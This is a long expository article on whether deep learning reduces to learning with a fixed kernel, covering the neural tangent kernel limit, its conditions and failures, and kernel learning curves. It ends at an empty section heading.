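# Does deep learning reduce to learning with a fixed kernel?

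## What is being claimed when deep learning is called kernel learning?

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples. Kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms, make predictions by using a similarity function to compare a new input with stored training examples. A series of theorems since 2018 has shown that, under certain conditions, a very wide neural network trains exactly as a kernel method does, with a similarity function that depends on the network's design and not on the data.

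Some writers draw a much broader conclusion, that deep learning is a kernel method. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025), for example, concludes from the theorem about infinitely wide networks that deep learning, in its idealised modern form, is "fundamentally a statistical kernel method". Whether this follows from the theorem depends on what the claim means, and people use it to mean at least four different things.

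### Networks and how they train

Supervised learning starts with n training examples, each an input xᵢ (such as a photograph) with a label yᵢ (the right answer for that input). The aim is to find a function that also gives good answers on inputs outside the training set.

A neural network is a formula f(x; θ) for such a function, where x is the input and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden layers' output.

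Training begins from random weights. A loss L(θ) measures how badly the network does on the training examples, for instance by the average squared difference between f(xᵢ; θ) and yᵢ. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the small number η is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples, because computing the gradient over all of them takes too much computation.

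It is not obvious why this works. The loss is a non-convex function of the weights, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. Modern networks are also usually overparametrised (they have more parameters than training examples). Many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly but give different predictions on other inputs, and nothing in the loss picks out a setting that predicts well. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, called it seemingly paradoxical that a large network can fit random labels and still predict well after training on real ones. They added that kernel methods behave the same way, which is one reason to suspect a connection.

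### Feature maps, kernels and the kernel norm

A feature map φ turns an input x into a vector φ(x), and a linear model on those features predicts with the inner product ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where w is a vector of weights. For example, with φ(x) = (1, x, x²), linear regression can fit parabolas. The feature map is chosen in advance, and learning adjusts only the weights.

The kernel that belongs to φ is K(x, x') = ⟨φ(x), φ(x')⟩, a score for how similar two inputs are. In *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) define a kernel without starting from a feature map, as a symmetric function K for which the sum of cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j is never negative, for any points xᵢ and coefficients cᵢ. Every such function is the inner product of some feature map, possibly one with infinitely many coordinates. Their first example is the Gaussian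 kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖²/γ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The algorithm needs only these scores, so users never write down the kernel's features.

A neural network with frozen hidden layers fits this description. The hidden layers compute φ, the output layer's weights are w, and training only the output layer is linear regression on fixed features. Ordinary training also changes the hidden layers, and the dispute is about how much that change matters.

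Kernel regression chooses the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The first term is the training error. The second is the ridge penalty, with strength λ, on the kernel norm ‖f‖. This norm is the length of the shortest weight vector w that produces f from the kernel's features, and it is infinite if no weight vector does. The solution has a closed formula:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), with α = (G + nλI)⁻¹y.

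Here G is the Gram matrix, the table of all scores K(xᵢ, xⱼ) between training inputs, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels. As λ shrinks to zero, the formula gives the function of smallest norm that passes through every training point, provided G is invertible. Kernel methods handle overparametrisation this way, by selecting one function from the many that fit the data.

The norm also determines how simple a function is for a given kernel. Between two inputs, f can change by at most ‖f‖ times the distance between their feature vectors, so a function with a small norm gives similar outputs for inputs that are similar under the kernel. Which functions are simple depends on how the features are scaled. With the features (1, x, 0.1x²), the function x needs a weight of 1 and has squared norm 1, while x² needs a weight of 10 and has squared norm 100. A different scaling could reverse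 the order.

### A kernel regression by hand

Suppose there are two training points, x = 0 with label 1 and x = 2 with label 3, and let the kernel be K(x, x') = 1 + xx', which has the feature map (1, x). The scores are K(0, 0) = 1, K(0, 2) = 1 and K(2, 2) = 5. Without a ridge penalty the coefficients must satisfy

α₁ + α₂ = 1 and α₁ + 5α₂ = 3,

so both are ½. The predictor is ½K(x, 0) + ½K(x, 2) = ½ + ½(1 + 2x) = 1 + x. At the new input x = 1 it gives 2. Its weights on the features are (1, 1), so its squared norm is 2.

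A ridge penalty with λ = ½ adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix. The coefficients become 3/11 and 5/11, and the predictor becomes 8/11 + (10/11)x. It now predicts about 0.73 and 2.55 instead of the labels 1 and 3, but its squared norm falls to about 1.36.

If we keep the data, drop the penalty and change the kernel to 1 + x²x'², with features (1, x²), the same calculation gives α₁ = 7/8 and α₂ = 1/8. The predictor is then 1 + x²/2. It also passes through both training points, but at x = 1 it gives 1.5 instead of 2 because the kernel is different.

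If we add a third training point, x = 1 with label 2, the line 1 + x already passes through it. The second kernel can produce only functions of the form a + bx², and none of those passes through all three points. If the true function is the line, more data will not enable this kernel to learn it, because the kernel lacks the feature x and the training procedure cannot create it.

### What a reduction would bring

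Kernel regression is a convex problem with a formula for its solution, so if deep learning reduced to it, much of the theory of deep learning would already exist. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), the equivalence is attractive mainly because kernel methods are much better understood than neural networks. The practical gains could also be large. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe how theorists can use the kernel and the structure of the input data to predict the expected test error on a given target for networks in the kernel regime. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) note that one could use a kernel method instead of training the network, which may be simpler to run.

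If deep learning reduced to learning with a fixed kernel, we would have to give up the usual explanation of why it works. That explanation is that a network discovers useful features for itself, whereas someone who picks a kernel has to supply them. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that the limiting kernel of wide networks cannot capture feature learning because it does not evolve. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but according to Simon and colleagues, all the definitions require at least that the hidden layers' response to a given input change during training. A network that reduced to a fixed kernel would only reweight the features that its random starting weights happened to provide, and would never learn new ones.

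### Four claims

The statement "deep learning is kernel learning" can mean any of the following.

1. **The limit theorem.** As the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, with the weights scaled in a particular way, gradient descent on the network becomes gradient descent with a fixed kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs, and its limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights.

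2. **The approximation claim.** Networks of the size and kind that people actually train behave nearly as the limit predicts.

3. **The learnability claim.** Whatever a network can learn efficiently by gradient descent, a method with a fixed kernel can also learn efficiently.

4. **The representation claim.** Any network trained by gradient descent can take the form of a weighted sum of kernel values at the training points. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, derived an approximate formula of this kind in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020).

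Each claim requires different evidence. Claim 1 has been proved mathematically, so no experiment on a finite network could refute it. One can still ask whether its assumptions, most importantly the scaling of the weights, resemble practice.

Claim 2 is empirical. One can train a network, run kernel regression with its NTK on the same data, and compare the errors. One can also measure whether the network's own tangent kernel stays constant during training. The results may well differ between tasks and between stages of training. There is already reason to doubt the claim as a general account of deep learning. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) reports a noticeable performance gap between NTK regression and practical deep networks, and Simon and colleagues say that the linearised picture often overstates how much data a network needs.

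Settling claim 3 requires theorems about learning problems. Malach and colleagues ask whether anything learnable by gradient descent on a neural network is also learnable with a kernel. To show that the answer is no, it is enough to find one family of problems that networks learn efficiently and that every kernel of reasonable size fails on. How strong that answer is depends on what we require of the kernel. We can require it to match the network's accuracy or only to do slightly better than always predicting zero, and to do so under one fixed input distribution or under every distribution.

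*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* supports the kernel view by proving that if a model can learn a target by mini-batch gradient descent with no assumptions about the data distribution, then with high probability a polynomial-sized combination of random features approximates that target. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether a linear model can learn everything that ordinary networks learn under all input distributions. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that a linear model cannot learn all of it. The proof uses dimension complexity, the smallest number of fixed features with which a linear rule can reproduce every function in a class exactly. Barzilai's class needs more features than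 any fixed power of the network's training time. The two results do not contradict each other, because exact reproduction is a stricter requirement than the approximation in the random-features theorem.

Claim 4 also rests on a derivation. The kernel in Domingos's formula accumulates along the whole path that the weights take during training, so nobody can write it down until training is over.

The claims are also fairly independent. Claim 1 could be true and claim 2 false if real networks are too narrow or use a different scaling. Evidence that a network's kernel changes during training counts against claim 2 but not claim 3, because some other fixed kernel might do just as well. A problem constructed so that every kernel does badly refutes claim 3 but provides little evidence about whether the NTK is a good approximation on ordinary photographs. Claim 4 is compatible with any of these outcomes,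 which is a reason to doubt that it can support much.

### Why the kernel has to come first

Almost any predictor is a kernel method if one may choose the kernel afterwards. Let g be a finished network, trained in any way at all, and define K(x, x') = g(x)g(x'). This is a legitimate kernel with a single feature, g itself. Give kernel regression one training point x₁ with label g(x₁), assuming that this is not zero. The formula returns

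f(x) = g(x)g(x₁) · g(x₁)/g(x₁)² = g(x).

Kernel regression recovers the whole network from one example, and the result has a kernel norm of 1, which makes it very simple by that measure. But all the learning happened in the choice of kernel. Malach and colleagues rule this out by defining a learning problem as a family of possible targets, all of which must be learned with one kernel chosen in advance.

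The claim also becomes empty if it allows kernels that are too rich. On a finite set of inputs, let K(x, x') be 1 when the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Every function on the set has a finite norm under this kernel. But a predictor trained with it outputs 0 at every input outside the training set, so it learns nothing beyond the training examples. This is why claim 3 includes the word "efficiently" and the theorems about it limit the norm or the number of features.

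"Set by the architecture" is a stronger condition than "fixed". A kernel that an expert designs for images is fixed, and so is one built from unlabelled photographs, because both are chosen before the labels are used. Neither has to depend on a network's architecture. Claims 1 and 2 concern only the kernel that the architecture determines. Claim 3 allows any fixed kernel, so it is harder to refute, and refuting it would tell us more.

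Some of the disagreement is about whether a kernel method must have a fixed kernel. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, describe the usual practice, in which a person picks the kernel and an algorithm then fits the coefficients. In the lecture slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, Domingos allows the kernel to be "predefined or learned", and on that definition concludes that deep networks are "just kernel machines with a particular kernel". But a learned kernel can contain every feature the network learned during training, so this definition does not justify the word "just".

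## Why does a very wide network train like a kernel method?

In the limit theorem, the kernel of an infinitely wide network is set before training and stays the same throughout. To see why, we need the chain rule and an estimate of how large sums of random numbers get. We start with an untrained network, which is the easiest case.

### The untrained network

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and a single output,

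f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x),

where σ is the nonlinearity, wⱼ is the vector of weights into neuron j and aⱼ is that neuron's output weight. Draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For any given input, the sum then has N independent random terms with mean zero. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of √N rather than N, and the factor 1/√N brings the output back to order one (a size that neither grows nor shrinks with N). By the central limit theorem, the distribution of f(x) approaches a Gaussian as N grows.

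The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. This process has mean zero, so its covariance describes it completely:

C(x, x') = E[σ(w·x)σ(w·x')].

This is the average, over random weights w, of the product of a neuron's responses to the two inputs. It is called the NNGP kernel, for "neural network Gaussian process". Neal (1994) discovered the limit for networks with one hidden layer and showed that the Gaussian process exists, but did not calculate its covariance. Williams calculated the covariance for certain nonlinearities and weight distributions in *Computing with infinite networks*.

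*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to deep networks one layer at a time. If the inputs to one layer's neurons are Gaussian with a known covariance, each neuron in the next layer sums many independent terms, so its input is also Gaussian. Its covariance can be computed from the previous layer's by an average like the one above. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) gave a formal proof of convergence under broad conditions.

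C is therefore the limiting kernel of a network with frozen hidden layers. Training the hidden layers as well calls for a different kernel.

### From moving weights to moving outputs

Write θ₀ for the starting values of the weights θ. As long as the weights stay close to where they started, the output is roughly linear in them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩.

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Apart from the starting output, the right-hand side is a linear model with the feature map x ↦ ∇f(x; θ₀), which has one feature for every weight in the network. Its learned coefficients are the changes in the weights, θ − θ₀. The model can be a very complicated function of x, because the features are. Its kernel is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, which is the NTK.

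The same kernel appears if we follow training exactly, without the linear approximation. Let the loss be L = ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and make the steps so small that the weights move continuously (gradient flow). Then

dθ/dt = −∇L = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ).

The output at any input x, whether or not x is in the training set, changes only because the weights change. The chain rule therefore gives

df(x)/dt = ⟨∇f(x), dθ/dt⟩ = −Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

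where Kₜ(x, x') = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x')⟩ is the empirical NTK at time t. Each training example pushes the output at x by an amount equal to its own current error times the kernel between the two inputs. For instance, if the output at xᵢ is too low, training raises it there and also raises it at every x for which Kₜ(x, xᵢ) is positive.

This equation holds for a network of any width, but it does not by itself make the network a fixed-kernel method. The gradients depend on the weights, so K₀ varies from one random start to another and Kₜ changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, K₀ converges to a single non-random kernel, and Kₜ stays at that kernel as long as the total size of the training errors, summed over training, remains bounded.

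### Why the kernel stops changing

For the network with one hidden layer, the kernel is

K(x, x') = (x·x')(1/N)Σⱼ aⱼ²σ'(wⱼ·x)σ'(wⱼ·x') + (1/N)Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)σ(wⱼ·x').

The first part comes from the hidden weights and the second from the output weights. At the start of training, both parts are averages over N independent neurons, so by the law of large numbers they converge to their expected values as N grows, with random deviations of about 1/√N.

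The gradient of the output with respect to wⱼ is aⱼσ'(wⱼ·x)x/√N, which has size 1/√N, so each wⱼ has moved by about 1/√N by the time the network has fitted its examples. The neuron's contribution to the output is also scaled by 1/√N, so it changes by only about 1/N. Gradient descent moves all N neurons in directions that reduce the same errors, so these changes add up instead of cancelling. With N = 10,000, each neuron's weights move by about 0.01 and its contribution changes by about 0.0001, but the output changes by about 1.

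The kernel is an average over neurons, so their small changes do not add up in the same way. Each neuron's term shifts by about 1/√N, so the average can shift by at most about that much. It usually shifts less, because the gradient for wⱼ contains the factor aⱼ. Neurons with positive and negative output weights therefore move in opposite directions, and their effects on the kernel largely cancel, leaving a change of about 1/N.

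*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in terms of curvature. Within any fixed distance of the starting weights, the gradient of the network's output stays bounded as the width N grows, while the norm of its matrix of second derivatives shrinks like 1/√N, up to a logarithmic factor. The weights only have to move a bounded distance to fit the data, and over that distance the output has so little curvature that it nearly equals its linear expansion around the starting weights.

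The hidden layers still contribute to learning, even though no single neuron comes to respond to anything new in the infinite-width limit. Jacot and colleagues point out that each hidden neuron's activity changes by a vanishing amount but that the collective change is significant. The part of the kernel that comes from the hidden weights measures how much those weights contribute to learning.

### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

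For ReLU neurons, the averages can be calculated exactly. If two inputs x and x' have length 1 and the angle between them is γ, then x·x' = cos γ.

The slope σ' of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron's input is positive and 0 otherwise, and the average of aⱼ² is 1. The hidden-weight part of the kernel is therefore cos γ times the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs, which is (π − γ)/(2π). When γ is 60 degrees, the probability is 1/3 and cos γ is 1/2, so training the hidden weights contributes 1/6 to the kernel. For identical inputs, the probability is 1/2 and cos γ is 1, so the contribution is 1/2.

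The output-weight part is the NNGP kernel C. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the formula, which for inputs of length 1 is

C = [sin γ + (π − γ)cos γ]/2π.

At 60 degrees this is (0.866 + 1.047)/6.283, or about 0.3045. For identical inputs it is again 1/2. Other angles work the same way:

| Angle between inputs | First layer | Second layer | Whole kernel |
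|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 60° | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 120° | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppose the network's output starts at zero everywhere and there is one training example, x₁, with label 1. The training equation becomes df(x₁)/dt = 1 − f(x₁), so the output at x₁ rises as 1 − e⁻ᵗ. At an input 60 degrees from x₁, the output rises 0.47 times as fast and approaches 0.47. At the opposite input, −x₁, the output stays at zero because no ReLU neuron in this network is active on both x₁ and −x₁.

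For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues derived a recursion that computes the kernel without using the labels. Adding a layer turns the kernel K into K·D + C, where C is the new layer's NNGP kernel and D is the average product of the neurons' slopes at the two inputs. In the example, K starts as x·x' = 1/2, D is 1/3 and C is 0.3045, which gives 0.47 again.

### Where training ends

Once the kernel is constant, the training equation is linear and we can solve it. Let G and y again be the Gram matrix and the list of labels, and let f₀ be the list of starting outputs on the training inputs. At time t, the errors on the training set are

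e⁻ᴳᵗ(f₀ − y).

If G is invertible, they all shrink to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that it is invertible for distinct inputs of length 1, provided that the network has a hidden layer and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial. At a new input x, with k(x) for the list of kernel values between x and the training inputs, the output ends at

k(x)ᵀG⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀG⁻¹f₀].

The first term is kernel regression with the NTK and no ridge penalty. The bracketed term is what remains of the random function the network computed before training. It is zero at every training input and averages to zero over random initializations, but for a single network it may not be small at a new input. So the trained network matches kernel regression exactly if we average over many networks, or if we subtract a single network's initial output before training it.

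Kernel regression also has a Bayesian interpretation, as the best guess under a Gaussian process prior. Lee and colleagues found that this interpretation only partly carries over to infinitely wide trained networks. If we train only the output layer, the trained networks are random draws from the posterior of the NNGP. If we train all the layers, they still form a Gaussian process, but in general it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

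### The conditions, and what happens without them

Jacot and colleagues let the layer widths go to infinity one after another. Lee and colleagues proved a version of the result for hidden layers of equal, finite width N. For squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the gap between the network and its linear expansion stays below a constant times 1/√N throughout training, with probability close to 1. Both proofs assume a nonlinearity whose slope changes smoothly, which rules out ReLU. This assumption matters less than the other conditions. Jacot and colleagues thought it was a convenience, and both groups used ReLU networks in experiments.

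The theorem holds for a fixed training set as the width grows. The width needed depends on the examples, in particular on the smallest eigenvalue of G, which is close to zero when two inputs are nearly the same. Consider the two-layer ReLU network with two training inputs, labels 1 and −1, and a starting output of zero. To fit both labels, the linearised network has to move its weights by a total squared distance of 2/(1 − κ), where κ is the kernel between the inputs. This is about 3.8 if the inputs are 60 degrees apart and about 47 if they are 10 degrees apart. The farther the weights move, the more the network's curvature matters, so more neurons are needed to keep the linear expansion accurate. Large training sets tend to contain many such close pairs. In the proof by Lee and colleagues, the required width grows at least as fast as one over the fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue,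 but this is only a sufficient width, and real networks may need much less.

When a network is too narrow, its kernel varies with the random initialization and changes during training. Theorists can calculate some of these deviations as corrections in powers of 1/N, where N is the network's width. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, found that the first correction matches the kernel statistics of sampled networks from a width of about 20. So the theory can still describe a moderately narrow network well outside the strict limit, but no longer as a method with one fixed kernel.

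**A small learning rate.** A toy network makes it possible to see exactly what large steps do. Let f = (1/√N)Σⱼaⱼwⱼ, with no nonlinearity, one training input equal to 1, and label 0. The kernel at that input is a single number, λ = (1/N)Σⱼ(aⱼ² + wⱼ²). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the two quantities as follows:

f becomes f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/N),

λ becomes λ + (ηf²/N)(ηλ − 4).

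While f is of order one, λ changes by only about 1/N per step, and each step multiplies f by roughly 1 − ηλ. The output therefore shrinks if η is below 2/λ and grows if η is above it. A strictly linear model would then diverge, but in a finite network f² eventually becomes comparable to N. If η is still below 4/λ, λ then falls sharply, by the second equation, until η is below 2/λ and training converges.

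With N = 10,000, λ = 2, η = 1.5 and a starting output of 1, the output swings back and forth with growing size, reaching about 57 after seven steps. It then falls back to zero, and by the end λ has dropped from 2 to about 0.15. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) calls this behaviour a "catapult" and shows that the kernel's change does not vanish as the network gets wider. The number of steps before the drop grows like log N, so a limit that fixes the number of steps and then sends the width to infinity never includes the drop. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), wide networks in experiments train successfully at learning rates above the threshold. *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (2023) describes this phase as poorly understood compared with the lazy regime.

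The counting argument relied on the factor 1/√N in front of the sum. Most software leaves this factor out and instead draws smaller starting weights, with a variance of 1/N. Lee and colleagues showed that the result is the same if the learning rate also shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The kernel limit therefore holds under both conventions, but it depends on how the weights and the learning rate scale together. If the output factor is 1/N and the learning rate is raised to compensate, each neuron has to move by an amount that doesn't shrink as N grows, and the limit is no longer a fixed kernel.

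Squared loss gives each output a finite target. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which for two classes is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the output, with its sign flipped for examples of the second class. This loss keeps falling as z grows, so training never stops at a finite output. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that the empirical NTK then cannot stay close to the fixed one at any finite width if training goes on forever. Their proof is by contradiction. If the empirical NTK stayed close, its Gram matrix would remain safely invertible, and training would push the weights to infinity. But the kernel cannot stay close to its starting value while the weights go to infinity.

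This result applies to very long training. If we fix the training time and then widen the network, the kernel stays fixed under cross-entropy too, although there is no closed formula for the solution. Plenk and colleagues found two ways to keep it fixed for unlimited training. One is to penalise the distance between the weights and their starting values. The other is to give every class a positive target probability, as in label smoothing, a common technique that replaces targets of 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.9 and 0.1. With those targets, the best output is ln 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinity. In both cases, the network's outputs before the softmax, the function that converts them into probabilities, stay within roughly 1/√N of their linear expansion. If we count the softmax as part of the network, the kernel changes during training even in the infinite-width limit.

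**Depth relative to width.** The theorems hold the number of layers fixed. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, asked what happens to fully connected ReLU networks when the depth d grows together with the width n. They looked at the kernel K(x, x) at a single input before training and proved that

E[K²]/E[K]² is of the order of exp(5d/n),

up to constant factors. For a kernel that does not vary between random starts, this ratio would be 1. With 10 layers of 1,000 neurons the exponential is 1.05, and with 100 layers of 100 neurons it is about 148. A network as deep as it is wide therefore has a kernel that depends heavily on the random start, however many neurons it has in total.

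The kernel of such a network also changes during training. In the first step, its average change relative to its size is of the order of (d²/(n·n₀))exp(5d/n), where d is the depth, n is the width and n₀ is the number of input coordinates. For fixed depth this goes to zero like 1/n, but it does not if depth, width and input size all grow in proportion. Hanin and Nica suggest that very deep networks could learn features from data in this way. But they also note that fully connected ReLU networks are hard to train unless d/n is fairly small, and that typical convolutional networks are much wider than they are deep. Of all the conditions for a nearly fixed kernel, a small d/n is probably the one that ordinary networks come closest to meeting.

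### Finite networks compared with the limit

Jacot and colleagues ran small experiments along with their proofs. They trained ReLU networks of depth four on inputs from a circle, with ten random starts at each width. After 200 steps, the kernel had grown visibly at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000. In another experiment with only four training points, even networks of width 50 had roughly the spread of outputs that the limit predicts after training. They also noticed that narrower networks seemed to learn faster, and suggested that a growing kernel has the same effect as a growing learning rate.

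Lee and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They took a finite network, formed its linear expansion at the starting weights, and trained both on the same data, or used the closed formulas instead of training the linear version. They then checked whether the two agreed throughout training. This tests whether a particular network trains like its linear expansion, and does not require the network's kernel to match the infinite-width one.

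One test used a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons and 256 images of horses and planes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The linear predictions closely matched the network's outputs on individual images, its training and test losses, and randomly chosen single weights. The network's own starting kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. This fits the counting argument, since a finite kernel starts about 1/√N away from the limit but drifts by only about 1/N. Lee and colleagues measured that drift in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps, and found that it fell nearly as fast as 1/N.

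They also trained 100 networks with hidden layers of 8,192 neurons from different random starts. The mean and spread of the outputs matched the Gaussian process formulas throughout training.

In the most realistic test, Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a convolutional design popular in computer vision, with 1,024 channels in each layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used squared loss, momentum and small random batches, and the network stayed close to its linear version. Under cross-entropy, a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons also behaved much like its linear version on the full set of handwritten digits. Narrower networks matched their linear versions less closely under this loss, and early gaps became large later in training as the outputs kept growing.

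In further runs, the gap between the network and its linear version shrank as the width grew and increased as the training set grew from 32 to 4,096 examples. A larger network could offset the effect of more data on the gap.

Lee and colleagues concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may be operating in the linear regime. Their experiments are good evidence that the theorem holds at widths people can build, which was not obvious from the proofs. The experiments are weaker evidence about how people normally train, because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose learning rates small enough for the continuous-time equations to hold, and most of the close matches came from very wide networks with a few hundred examples. They also acknowledged that some layers of modern networks may be far from linear. A network can match its linear version even if both do the task poorly, and Lee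 and colleagues noted that whether infinitely wide networks predict better or worse than finite ones depends heavily on the architecture.

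## What can a fixed kernel learn, and how much data does it need?

A network that trains like its linear expansion predicts only as well as the kernel regression it matches. Its prediction error depends on the kernel, the distribution of the inputs and the function to be learned. Theorists can now calculate this error quite accurately, and Simon and colleagues count kernel methods among the settings where simple mathematics fully describes learning.

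### Which parts of a function come first

The calculation starts by splitting the target function into pieces. An eigenfunction of a kernel is a function φ for which the average of K(x, x')φ(x') over random inputs x' equals λφ(x). The number λ is its eigenvalue. If we scale the eigenfunctions so that each has an average square of 1, and choose them to be uncorrelated, the kernel is

K(x, x') = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x').

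The functions √λᵢφᵢ therefore work as features, and λᵢ is the average squared size of feature i. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) describes the eigenfunctions as the principal components of the feature vectors, the directions in which those vectors are most spread out. The eigenfunctions depend on both the kernel and the distribution of the inputs.

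If the target is a sum of components, f* = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ, its squared kernel norm is Σᵢ vᵢ²/λᵢ. A component with a small eigenvalue therefore adds a lot to the norm for its size, and kernel regression learns it late. During training, a network with a fixed kernel reduces its error along each eigenfunction at a rate roughly proportional to the eigenvalue, so a component whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller takes about 100 times as long to learn.

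The same order applies as the training set grows. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, review a set of equations, which several groups derived by different routes, that predict test error from the eigenvalues. With n examples and no ridge penalty, the first step is to find the number ζ that satisfies

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + ζ) = n.

On average, the predictor then contains a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + ζ) of component i. These fractions add up to n, so the predictor learns the equivalent of n complete components from n examples, mostly those with the largest eigenvalues. If the labels have no noise, the test error is the sum of (1 − fraction)²vᵢ², multiplied by n/(n − Σ fraction²), a factor that accounts for overfitting.

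For example, suppose a kernel has ten eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001. With 100 examples, ζ is about 0.01, and the predictor captures 99% of each of the ten large components but only 9% of each of the thousand small ones. If the target is one of the ten, the test error is about 0.0001, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. If it is one of the thousand, the test error is about 1.01, so kernel regression does no better than predicting zero. Reducing that error to 0.51 takes about 510 examples, even though the target is a single function, because learning one of the small components takes as many examples as learning all thousand equally well.

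These equations are approximations. Their derivation assumes that the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables, which Turnbull and Simon say is not true of any realistic problem. The predictions still match numerical experiments closely, even for fairly small n.

### Representing a function is not learning it

If a kernel's eigenvalues are all positive, sums of its eigenfunctions can approximate any reasonable function as closely as we like. Many common kernels have this property. It doesn't determine how many examples the learning takes, though defenders of kernel methods sometimes cite it as evidence of the methods' power.

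In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) point out that the classical guarantees for a fixed small error require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the input dimension d. These guarantees are of little use for modern problems, which typically have d of at least 100 and 10,000 to 100 million examples. They ask instead what error a kernel method can reach when the number of examples is some power of d.

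Their answer applies to rotation-invariant kernels and to inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions (isotropic inputs). A kernel is rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation to both inputs doesn't change its score. The NTK of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant at any depth, because the network's starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian that is the same in every direction.

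The theorem shows that, for such kernels, if n is well above d^ℓ but well below d^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression with a small enough penalty learns the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ, and essentially nothing else. No other choice of coefficients in the weighted sum of kernel values does better, even if they are chosen with full knowledge of the target. With the same kernel, changing the loss function or the training procedure therefore doesn't help.

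The barrier comes from the kernel's rotational symmetry. Take the functions x₁³ − 3x₁ and x₂³ − 3x₂, which in high dimension have almost no linear part. A rotation turns one into the other without changing the kernel, so the two must be equally hard to learn. In fact, all purely cubic functions share one eigenvalue, so the kernel doesn't favor x₁³ − 3x₁ over the rest. Learning that one function therefore takes enough data to learn all of them, and they form a space of dimension about d³/6.

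The barrier for kernels also follows from the form of the predictor, Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ). On the sphere, each term depends only on the angle between x and one training input, so the predictor is a network with one hidden layer of n neurons. Its hidden weights are the training inputs, which point in random directions. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that too few random neurons cannot combine into a high-degree function, so a kernel predictor with too few training inputs cannot learn one.

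As n grows, the error therefore falls in steps. For example, the target x₁³ is the sum of a linear part, 3x₁, with a variance of about 9, and a cubic part, x₁³ − 3x₁, with a variance of about 6. Once n is well above d, the error drops to about 40% of its starting value. It stays there while the kernel learns quadratic functions, and falls again only when n approaches d³.

### The numbers for a small colour image

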